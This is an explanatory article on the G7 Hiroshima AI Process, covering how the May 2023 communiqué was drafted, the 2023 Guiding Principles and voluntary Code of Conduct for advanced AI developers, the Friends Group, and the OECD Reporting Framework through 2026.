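# The G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué of May 2023 and the Hiroshima AI Process

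## What did the G7 leaders agree on AI in Hiroshima, and how was the text drafted?

The Hiroshima AI process is a series of intergovernmental discussions on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) ordered it on 20 May 2023, in a single sentence of the long communiqué from their summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Much of the surrounding text came from a meeting of the G7's digital ministers three weeks earlier, where members had disagreed about how far to align their rules on AI. By the end of 2023, the process had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems.

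### The G7 and its earlier work on AI

The G7 is an informal group of seven industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part in its discussions but does not chair its summits. According to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *G7*, the group has no secretariat, budget or permanent staff, so it relies heavily on the presidency, which passes to another member each year. The presiding country proposes the agenda and drafts the communiqué, the joint statement that the leaders issue at a summit. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the text, which by tradition includes some of the main conclusions of earlier ministers' meetings. Japan held the presidency in 2023, so Japanese officials drafted the ministers' text in April and the leaders' text in May.

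A communiqué is a political statement and creates no legal duties. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes G7 decisions as "not legally binding" but influential, because many other countries and international organisations look to them. The leaders can still instruct their own ministers, and they used the Hiroshima communiqué to do so.

AI had been on the G7's agenda since 2016, when ministers responsible for information technology discussed it under an earlier Japanese presidency. The 2023 ministers said that discussion had helped lead to the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is an intergovernmental body that analyses policy and writes standards for its mostly wealthy members. Its principles on trustworthy AI date from 2019, and the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* calls them the first intergovernmental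 standard on the subject. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* notes that they too are a recommendation without legal force.

Practical work went to a separate body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France led its creation, and 14 states and the European Union launched it in 2020, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its projects drew on expert support centres in Paris and Montreal, and Japan later added a third, which the ITU Association of Japan describes in *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). When the G7 turned to generative AI in 2023, it could therefore ask one existing organisation for analysis and another, GPAI, for projects.

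### The months after ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The South China Morning Post reported that it had 100 million users in less than three months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. Japanese officials later listed these two releases first in a timeline of how the Hiroshima process began, before any diplomatic meeting (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

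Italy was the first G7 member to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data for ChatGPT in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). ChatGPT went offline there and returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the authority's conditions, according to Fortune (2023). Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law for all its member states. On 27 April EU lawmakers reached a preliminary agreement on a new draft that included copyright protection measures for generative AI.

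Japan's government was far more welcoming. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive in Tokyo in April and then declared support for industrial uses of AI, according to The Daily Star's *Japan supports industrial use of AI*. By mid-May, at least six of his ministers had publicly promoted ChatGPT, according to *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023). Sim also reports that an unnamed government source told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that Japan was a tortoise overtaking hares that had stopped to rest because of regulation.

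Kishida nonetheless wanted international rules, and wanted Japan to lead in making them. On 19 April he told executives of regional newspapers that the summit would take up ChatGPT and that "International rules need to be created", as quoted in BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). On 11 May he attended the first meeting of his AI Strategy Council, a new advisory panel. Its chair was Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, according to Science Japan's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023). Kishida told the panel that AI had both potential and risks, and that Japan had to lead on it as G7 president, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Four days later, before the leaders met, he publicly referred to a "Hiroshima AI Process".

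### The ministers' text at Takasaki

The G7's digital and technology ministers met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, a city northwest of Tokyo. The chairs were Japan's ministers Taro Kono (digital affairs), Takeaki Matsumoto (communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (industry). AI was one of six themes. Most of Kono's closing press conference (Kono, *April 30th Press Conference*) was about an agreement on moving data across borders, which staff had worked on through the night. Generative AI came up near the end as "a global hot topic". A participant, however, told the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun that every minister had talked about AI.

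The members arrived with different aims. Nishimura said beforehand that Japan hoped for agreement on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", according to Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023). Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president, expected a political agreement on the AI Act within the year. France, which the Act would bind, was somewhere between the two. Its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed a pause in AI development, wanted democracies to set guardrails, and spoke of exceptions for small developers.

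The only detailed account of the drafting comes from Yomiuri, whose stories Asia News Network republished in English. By 20 April its reporters had learned that, under a draft, G7 members would aim for coherent governance and share technology and evaluation criteria (Asia News Network, *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI*, 2023). A second story, published on 2 May, reported that the mid-April drafts had contained a policy of aiming for consistent AI rules across the G7, which the European side strongly resisted, according to Yomiuri's sources (Asia News Network, 2023). Negotiators also considered a phrase on assessing AI models under common standards, but the final declaration did not include it. The EU wanted to describe intergovernmental talks on AI rules as a "long-term goal". At Japan's initiative, the ministers eventually settled on the word "interoperability".

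According to Yomiuri, the European members, which were preparing the strictest law, opposed common rules because they feared losing the freedom to impose tougher ones. In its account, any common rule would have been a compromise with Japan and the United States, which were both wary of regulation. The motive is less well supported than the rest of the story, because the paper attributes the resistance to its sources but says only that the Europeans were thought to have this fear, and it quotes no European official about it. Both stories also come from one newspaper, in the host country.

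The published text fits the account reasonably well. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", meaning that different national rules should work together, and accepted in the same sentence that policy instruments may vary from member to member. The draft had common standards for assessing models, but the declaration says more mildly that tools such as technical standards "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems", which does not require a shared pass mark. The ministers also acknowledged a need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance". They used "agile", Japan's preferred adjective, in the passage on emerging technologies but not in the AI section.

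The G7 members all agreed that AI policies should be "risk-based and forward-looking" and should preserve an open environment for development. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka warned against reading much into the shared term "risk-based". The draft EU law sorted AI systems into four classes of risk according to their purpose and user; social scoring by governments, for example, counted as unacceptable. The risk framework of the American standards agency NIST instead has an organisation assess each system by the likelihood and severity of harm. Habuka wrote that the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive binding law, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. He concluded that the G7 had not tried to harmonise the two approaches.

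The ministers also endorsed a one-page action plan on interoperability. In it the G7 members undertook to

- raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help stakeholders take part in writing them, and encourage their adoption
- hold a workshop or roundtable on governance frameworks and on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes
- work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on ways to measure trustworthiness
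- encourage developing and emerging economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles.

The plan has no dates and names no one as responsible for any item, but the reasoning behind it is practical. Habuka explained that two countries with different laws can understand each other's assessments if they accept the same technical standard.

The ministers committed to very little on generative AI itself. They recognised a need to take stock "in the near term", wrote that they planned to convene discussions, and suggested some topics. The Japanese hosts expressed more urgency. On the same day, the summary in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) described these discussions as due "as soon as possible", a phrase missing from the AI section of the declaration.

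### The leaders' text

The summit ran from 19 to 21 May. The leaders discussed AI on the first day, at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that President Joe Biden briefed the others on a recent White House meeting with executives from companies including Google and Microsoft, and on his government's work on a framework for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of trying to "align approaches" internationally, called the talks "a good start", and said that officials would now work out the right format for discussing norms and standards.

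AI was a small item at this summit. In the communiqué's preamble, the G7 (2023) leaders listed ten aims they were determined to pursue with others. The tenth, after migration, was to advance discussions on "inclusive artificial intelligence (AI) governance and interoperability" to achieve trustworthy AI in line with shared democratic values. Kishida's opening statement to reporters on 21 May, published in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio* (2023), covers nuclear disarmament, Ukraine, food, climate, health, economic security and China, but does not mention AI.

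The substance of the leaders' agreement on AI is in paragraph 38, the first of two on digital policy. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) reproduces it in English alongside a provisional Japanese translation. The leaders conceded that international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies. They said governance should therefore keep changing in line with democratic values, including fairness, accountability, transparency, safety, privacy and human rights. On AI standards and interoperability, they also accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" may differ between members.

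Three of the paragraph's eighteen sentences concern generative AI. In the first, the leaders recognised a need to take stock of it "immediately", and encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the effects of policy, and GPAI to run practical projects. In the second, they told "relevant ministers" to establish the Hiroshima AI process in an inclusive manner and in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. In the third, they wrote that the discussions "could include" governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use, but they required none of these topics. The rest of the paragraph covers matters such as child safety on online platforms, the metaverse and digital trade.

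Most of this came from Takasaki, in places word for word. The differences are easier to see side by side.

| Point | Ministers, Takasaki, 30 April | Leaders, Hiroshima, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on generative AI | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions" | Ministers to "establish the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group" |
| Urgency | Take stock "in the near term" | "Immediately take stock"; "by the end of this year" |
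| What may vary between members | "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" | "approaches and policy instruments" |
| How standards bodies should work | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| AI standards and the law | No equivalent wording | Standards work "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| Disinformation as a topic | "disinformation, including foreign information manipulation" | "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation" |
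| The other four topics | Governance, intellectual property, transparency, responsible use | The same |
| Risk-based regulation | AI policies should be "risk-based and forward-looking" | Absent from paragraph 38 |
| OECD AI Principles | Named as the basis for trustworthy AI | Absent from paragraph 38 |

The first change mattered most. The ministers had planned to hold discussions at some point, and the heads of government instructed them to do so through a named process with a working group and two partner organisations. The ministers had already chosen the subjects, so the leaders contributed authority and speed.

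Two of the smaller edits suited governments that were writing AI laws. One removed the phrase "private sector-led", so the text kept the standards bodies but no longer said that companies should lead them. The other added words on legally binding frameworks, which committed the leaders to an approach to AI standards that respects binding law. There is no record of who asked for these changes. The EU is the obvious candidate, and the edits would be consistent with the concern that Yomiuri reported from the ministers' meeting at Takasaki, but on Habuka's account Canada was also pursuing binding rules. Yomiuri's reporting does not cover the sherpas' negotiations that followed that meeting. The leaders also did not explain how a technical standard and a law should fit together in practice. Habuka pointed out that a company can meet an international standard and still face conflicting legal requirements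 in different countries.

The removal of "like-minded" is harder to interpret. An editor might have cut the word simply because the ministers' sentence was awkward, since it described the members' approaches as both like-minded and varying. Or a member may have wanted to claim less agreement than the ministers had. The reversed wording on disinformation could also have had no political motive, but it changes the meaning. The ministers wrote about disinformation in general, with foreign manipulation as one kind. Read strictly, the leaders' version starts from foreign manipulation and leaves out false content that people produce at home.

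The leaders probably left out "risk-based" and the OECD AI Principles more to save space than to back away from either. They had one paragraph where the ministers had ten, and they expressly welcomed the action plan, which includes support for the principles.

The result was modest compared with Kishida's call in April for international rules. The Democrat-Gazette described the leaders as making AI a priority while "failing to come to any significant conclusions" about how to handle it. That is accurate for the text of 20 May, which contains no rule for any developer or government. A forum for further talks may have been the most that all the members would agree to, given what had happened to the idea of consistent rules at Takasaki.

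### An ambiguous deadline

The leaders told ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI Process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". This could mean that ministers had until the end of December either to set up the process or to finish the discussions, depending on whether the deadline applies to "establish" or "discussions".

Japan's documents support two readings of the deadline. In the provisional Japanese translation of the communiqué, the leaders instruct ministers to found (創設する) the process within the year. The Japanese summary of the lunch on 19 May is more demanding, and has ministers discussing generative AI promptly and reporting their results within the year.

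News reports differed in the same way. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the G7 would start the initiative "later this year", and RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* said the leaders would launch discussions this year. Reuters' *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*, which relied on the lunch summary, said ministers would report results by the end of the year, as did Gulf News. The Democrat-Gazette also gave this stricter version in its account of the communiqué.

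The choice mattered because the lenient deadline was very easy to meet. Japan launched the process and held the first working group on 30 May, ten days after the communiqué. If the leaders had asked only for the process to start, the ministers would have met the deadline that day. Slides of 28 June from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023), still give both versions, on separate pages, but their timetable follows the stricter one. Members would answer a questionnaire on generative AI over the summer, then draft an outcome in the autumn for ministers to agree by about the end of the year. The working group consisted of the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. These officials had failed to agree on consistent rules in April, and now had about seven months to settle on an outcome they could all accept.

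## What did the process produce by the end of 2023?

The Hiroshima AI Process produced its main documents between September and December 2023, meeting the leaders' deadline even on its stricter reading. The OECD analysed a survey of the G7 members, the digital ministers outlined ten principles, and the leaders issued eleven Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers. On 1 December the ministers added a twelfth principle and endorsed all of this as a single package called the Comprehensive Policy Framework.

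### The OECD's report on members' priorities

Japan sent the G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI in June 2023 and asked the OECD to analyse the answers, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a paper for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC. The OECD's report, *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI*, came out on 7 September. Its first chapter traces the technology's development, and its second covers the questionnaire answers.

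Disinformation ranked first among the risks. Every respondent named it, along with the manipulation of opinion it makes possible, and most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner later listed the risks in the same order for parliamentarians, with bias and discrimination fourth, according to openparliament.ca. All members named three benefits: productivity gains, innovation and entrepreneurship, and solutions to global challenges. According to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), they also stressed health care and the climate.

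These are the opinions of seven governments, so "most" could mean as few as four. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) calls the results "a snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023. The report also drew on press monitoring, which showed a steep rise in incidents involving generative AI since 2022, but this count partly reflects how much journalists were writing about AI after ChatGPT's release.

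### Ten draft principles in September

Takeaki Matsumoto, Japan's communications minister, chaired a one-hour online meeting of the ministers on 7 September. *G7広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2023) describes their statement as an interim result. In that statement, the G7 (2023) ministers called a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving so quickly. They used the term advanced AI systems mainly for generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

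The ministers then listed ten principles that a finished text could include. Developers would consider safety and societal risks before release, look for vulnerabilities afterwards, publish their models' capabilities and limits, share information with governments and others, and disclose how they manage risk. They would also invest in security, help users recognise AI-generated content, prioritise research on risks, work on problems such as climate change, and support technical standards. The ministers promised only to keep considering copyright and data protection, which had ranked close behind disinformation in the survey.

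### What changed by 30 October

On 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct and called on developers to commit to the Code (G7, 2023). Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, as VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted, and Britain's AI Safety Summit opened two days later. The two G7 documents share eleven almost identical headings. *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* gives a short explanation under each, while the Code gives more detailed actions.

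In less than eight weeks the negotiators had made the September list broader and, in most places, firmer. The October version extends the first principle from measures before release to the whole life cycle of a system, from design to use. The negotiators dropped the word "endeavor" from the second principle and extended the principle to incidents and patterns of misuse. They added incident reporting to the fourth, which had covered information sharing by developers. Under the fifth, developers should now carry out their risk management policies as well as disclose them, and should ground them in a "risk-based approach", a phrase the leaders had not used in their paragraph on AI in May.

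A few items in the Code are weaker than in the draft. Developers should mark AI-generated content only "where technically feasible" and adopt international standards "where appropriate", whereas the draft had referred to alignment with those standards. The heading on research no longer includes environmental risks, although the text under it mentions them.

The new eleventh item covers the data that goes into AI systems and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, the two subjects the ministers had left open in September.

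### Testing and the dangers to look for

Under the first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should use both internal and independent external tests, and combine several methods. The G7 named only one method, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. To support testing, developers should make the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system traceable, and keep their technical documentation up to date.

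The G7 also named seven kinds of danger for developers to consider when they design these tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop or acquire
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- risks to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
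- models that copy themselves or train other models
- risks to society and individuals, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

This order differs from the survey's. Every respondent had named disinformation as a risk, but here it is only an example under the sixth item, well below weapons and cyberattacks. Earlier commitments made in Washington may partly explain the difference. Inflection AI, a developer that endorsed the Code on its release, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the text built on existing commitments such as those made at the White House in July. If so, less of the Code was new to the American companies that had made those commitments than its length suggests.

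The action describes what to look for in far more detail than what to do with the results. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not define the term or set a test result at which a developer should hold back a release. It also did not specify who counts as an independent tester.

### The other ten actions

Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and respond to them. The G7 encouraged developers to let users and outside researchers report flaws, for example by offering bounties or prizes.

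Three actions deal with disclosure. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects such as bias, and red-teaming results. Under action 4, they should share information with one another, governments and researchers, including on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Under action 5, they should publish their governance and risk management policies, including privacy policies for users' prompts and the systems' outputs, and train their staff in them.

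Action 6 covers security, especially the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. The G7 therefore asked developers to store the weights in a secure environment, restrict access, and run a programme to detect threats from insiders.

Under action 7, on content provenance, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can identify AI-generated content. The attached data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers should also "endeavor" to build tools that let people check whether a piece of content came from a particular system. 上河辺 reports that GPAI had gone further in July 2023, proposing that developers demonstrate a reliable detection tool as a condition of releasing a model. The G7 had technical reasons for caution. The OECD wrote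 in 2024 that, based on current research, there was no reliable way to detect AI-generated content, even with watermarks.

The G7 asked developers to prioritize research on safety and on social harms, including disinformation and harm to children (action 8). It also asked them to prioritize systems that address the climate crisis, health and education, and to support public education about AI (action 9). It encouraged them to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them, including standards for watermarking, testing and cybersecurity (action 10).

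The last action, on data, is also one of the weakest. The G7 encouraged developers to manage the quality of training data to reduce bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". The Code mentions copyright nowhere else. The corresponding Guiding Principle does not mention copyright but supports "appropriate transparency of training datasets", whereas the Code lists transparency as one of several measures that developers could take. The difference matters to authors and artists, who can hardly object to a use of their work that they do not know about. The actions on information sharing and security also mention intellectual property, but they seem mainly concerned with developers' own secrets.

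### A voluntary text

The G7 addressed the Code to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", whether they are companies, universities, civil society groups or public bodies. It set no threshold of size or capability, so developers largely decide for themselves whether the Code applies to them.

Under both October documents, developers should not build or release advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, enable or promote criminal misuse, or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights. These categories are very general, and unlike the draft EU law, they do not rule out any particular system or use. The G7 did not explain why the Guiding Principles use the phrase "enable criminal misuse" and the Code uses "promote criminal misuse". A developer whose freely available model later helps fraudsters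 may have enabled misuse without promoting it, so the Code, read literally, is less strict.

The Code is voluntary. There is no penalty for ignoring it, and no one verifies compliance, although the G7 reminded developers to obey the laws that already apply to them. The G7 also encouraged developers to assess themselves and promised to propose monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and GPAI. That promise later led to a public reporting scheme.

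### Disagreement and consultation

The talks over the Code are less publicly documented than the ministers' meeting in April, and most of the evidence of disagreement is in the Code's wording. As in April, the EU started out in favour of binding law, and Japan and the United States in favour of guidance. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that the United States has historically favoured the G7, the OECD and GPAI as forums for working with like-minded democracies.

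The documents accommodate both sides. In September the ministers wrote that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments" or a combination. The October texts still let jurisdictions differ but drop the list of instruments. Under these texts, developers are also meant to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The EU could read this as a stopgap until its law took effect, and the words "and/or" did not oblige Japan or the United States to pass a law of their own.

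The passage on monitoring is less consistent. The governments first "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, but two lines later they describe monitoring mechanisms as something "which we may explore to develop". This may be a compromise between members who wanted outside oversight and members who did not. It could equally reflect hurried drafting, since the sentence is clumsy in other ways.

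The record of public consultation is also thin. In September the ministers said that they planned to seek views from academia, civil society, governments and industry. The following month Japan hosted the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, in Kyoto and used it to hear from people outside the G7. Digital Watch's *Opening Session*, a summary of one of the forum's sessions, lists international organisations, governments, AI developers, other companies, researchers and civil society among those whose opinions fed into the process. However, the leaders ordered a broad consultation, including in developing countries, in the same statement in which they welcomed the finished Code. In December the ministers thanked "numerous stakeholders around the globe" for taking part, but did not name them or identify any change that resulted. Outsiders may well have influenced the text, but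 the published statements do not show where.

### The December package

The ministers met online again on 1 December and endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which consists of the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a set of joint projects. The ministers called it "the first successful international framework" of principles and a code for advanced AI (G7, 2023). Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* likewise calls it the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on. The claim holds only for advanced systems, because the OECD and UNESCO had already issued recommendations on AI in general.

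Most of the package already existed. The main addition was a version of the Guiding Principles for "all AI actors", including businesses that deploy AI systems and people who use them. The eleven principles apply to these actors where relevant, and the ministers specified that users of open-source systems are not exempt. Under a twelfth principle, everyone should improve their own and others' digital literacy, including awareness of how advanced AI can spread disinformation, and cooperate to identify new risks.

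The best-defined joint project was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, through which the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and other partners aimed to test ideas for promoting trust and countering disinformation. The ministers also expected projects from GPAI's planned centre in Tokyo. In September they had suggested research on how to tell AI-generated disinformation from other content.

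The ministers also wrote a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024, as the leaders had asked. They intended to win support from governments outside the G7, persuade more developers to commit to the Code, propose monitoring tools and continue the joint projects. They also planned a website listing the organisations that had committed, but the plan set no target for the number of organisations.

Of the five topics that the leaders had suggested in May, transparency and disinformation each received several measures, while copyright received a single clause. One reason may be that copyright law was unsettled. The OECD noted in 2024 that courts were still deciding whether developers may train models on protected works without permission, and that national rules differed. A detailed common position would have required the members to settle a question that was still open in their own legal systems.

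| Topic in the communiqué | In the Code of Conduct | Elsewhere in the package |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Action 5: publish and apply governance and risk management policies | Promise to propose monitoring tools; work plan for 2024 |
| Intellectual property, including copyright | Part of action 11; one clause on copyright | Heading of Guiding Principle 11, with no mention of copyright |
| Transparency | Action 3: public reports on significant releases; action 4: information sharing | Guiding Principle 11: transparency of training datasets |
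| Foreign information manipulation, including disinformation | Action 7: content provenance; an example among the dangers in action 1; research under action 8 | Global Challenge; an example in the twelfth principle |
| Responsible use | Action 2: monitoring for misuse; action 9: socially useful systems and digital literacy | Twelfth principle, for all AI actors |

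## How was the process carried on after Japan's presidency?

Two plans from December 2023 shaped most of the later work. One was to win support from governments outside the G7, and the other was to find a way to monitor how developers apply the Code of Conduct. Japan pursued the first through a Friends Group of supporting countries, which grew from 49 members in May 2024 to 70 in August 2026. For the second, the OECD built a public Reporting Framework under Italy's presidency in 2024 and simplified it under France's in 2026. The Code's wording has not changed since October 2023.

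### The Friends Group

Kishida announced the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 in Paris, at an OECD ministerial meeting that Japan was chairing. Newsday reported that 49 countries and regions had signed up, and that Kishida named none of them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) lists the members as of October 2025, and the ministry's *News & Updates* gives the dates on which countries joined in 2024. Removing the later arrivals from the list leaves the original 49. The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of these, and Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States bring the total to 32. Only 17 founding members came from outside both the G7 and the EU, among them India, South Korea, Singapore and Mexico.

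Many of the countries that joined later are in Africa or Southeast Asia. Kenya, Nigeria, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined in 2024, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt in 2025. The Philippines, Senegal and Peru had joined by February 2026, according to the ministry's *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). China was not on the October 2025 list.

Joining the group commits a government to very little. Teramura and Iida (2025) write in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* that members "are expected to support the spirit" of the Guiding Principles and the Code. Iida chairs the group, which holds meetings and workshops where members share information about AI. A country can belong without passing a law or asking its companies to report, which helps explain how governments with very different rules can all be members.

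The group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, with senior officials from about 40 countries. Members presented their national policies, and Japan launched a Partners' Community for companies and other organisations. According to the ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, the 16 founding partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Partners help member governments understand and apply the Hiroshima documents, and they encourage more developers to report on the Code. Anthropic and the United Nations Development Programme joined later that year.

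| Date | Friends Group members, including the EU | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | – |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (members), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

The second Tokyo meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, drew 190 participants. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* shows that 34 of the 66 members attended. Nine countries took part at ministerial level: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. None of the other six G7 countries did, which suggests that the group mattered more to Japan than to its G7 partners, although ministers miss meetings for many reasons.

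Takemi, a University of Tokyo academic who has advised the Japanese government, takes a more favourable view in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. Takemi argues that the questionnaires, meetings and reports have given participants "a shared vocabulary and comparable practices". The shared vocabulary is easier to accept than the comparable practices, because a government can support the spirit of a document without changing what it does.

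### The Action Plan 2026

The March meeting ended with an Action Plan for the following year, which members and partners carry out voluntarily. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided it into two parts, governing AI and using it. The first part includes workshops on the Reporting Framework, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand, and a study of interoperability between the Hiroshima AI Process and participants' own governance frameworks. Singapore and Japan will also compare the Code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The second part covers training courses in Japan, run by the World Bank and the Japanese government, and the exchange of examples of AI use.

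The projects differ greatly in substance. SaferAI offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks to society from the most advanced AI, and Adobe offered a seminar on recording where digital content comes from. Several other companies mostly described what they were already doing. Autodesk, for example, listed its published principles and the free software it gives to students. The United Nations Development Programme included a plan to mobilise $10 billion and unlock 40 million jobs by 2035, which a one-year plan can hardly achieve. The group set no common targets, so it will be difficult to judge in 2027 whether the plan succeeded.

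### From monitoring tools to a questionnaire

The G7 promised monitoring tools in 2023 without specifying what they would be. Italy made them a priority of its presidency. At Trento on 15 March 2024, the G7's industry and digital ministers committed to introducing "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code" and turned to the OECD to develop them. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society group, quotes this passage. The G7 leaders backed the work at their Apulia summit in June.

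The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, then tested it from 9 July to 6 September. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, according to the Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. Every G7 country except France and Italy was represented, along with five countries outside the group.

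After the pilot, the presidency planned to compare the questionnaire with existing reporting schemes, shorten it where they overlapped, and build an online form, which suggests that participants had found the draft long or repetitive. The digital ministers discussed the results at Cernobbio on 15 October and aimed to finish by the end of the year. The G7 settled the final version on 26 December, and the OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, about fifteen months after the leaders' first promise.

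### How an organisation reports

Organisations complete the questionnaire on the OECD's website. The first version had 39 items in seven sections. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, matches them to the eleven actions of the Code.

| Section of the questionnaire | Related actions in the Code |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
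| 2. Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 |

In the first version, organisations answered largely in their own words. For instance, under provenance, a developer would explain whether and how it marks AI-generated content. The OECD publishes all the answers, lists the organisation on its website and displays a logo the G7 agreed for the scheme. It invites organisations to update their reports every year.

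There is no certification, so each organisation checks its own conduct against the Code and publishes its answers for readers to judge. This is weak monitoring, because a journalist or competitor can challenge a published answer but cannot inspect the organisation's practices to verify it. Still, the answers give outsiders specific claims to challenge, which the Code alone did not.

### Version 2.0

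The OECD began piloting a revised framework in March 2026, with organisations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May. The new version keeps the seven sections but changes some questions. Several now combine tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one describes it. According to the OECD (2026), the framework also distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, which put AI systems into use, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them in full. New questions cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

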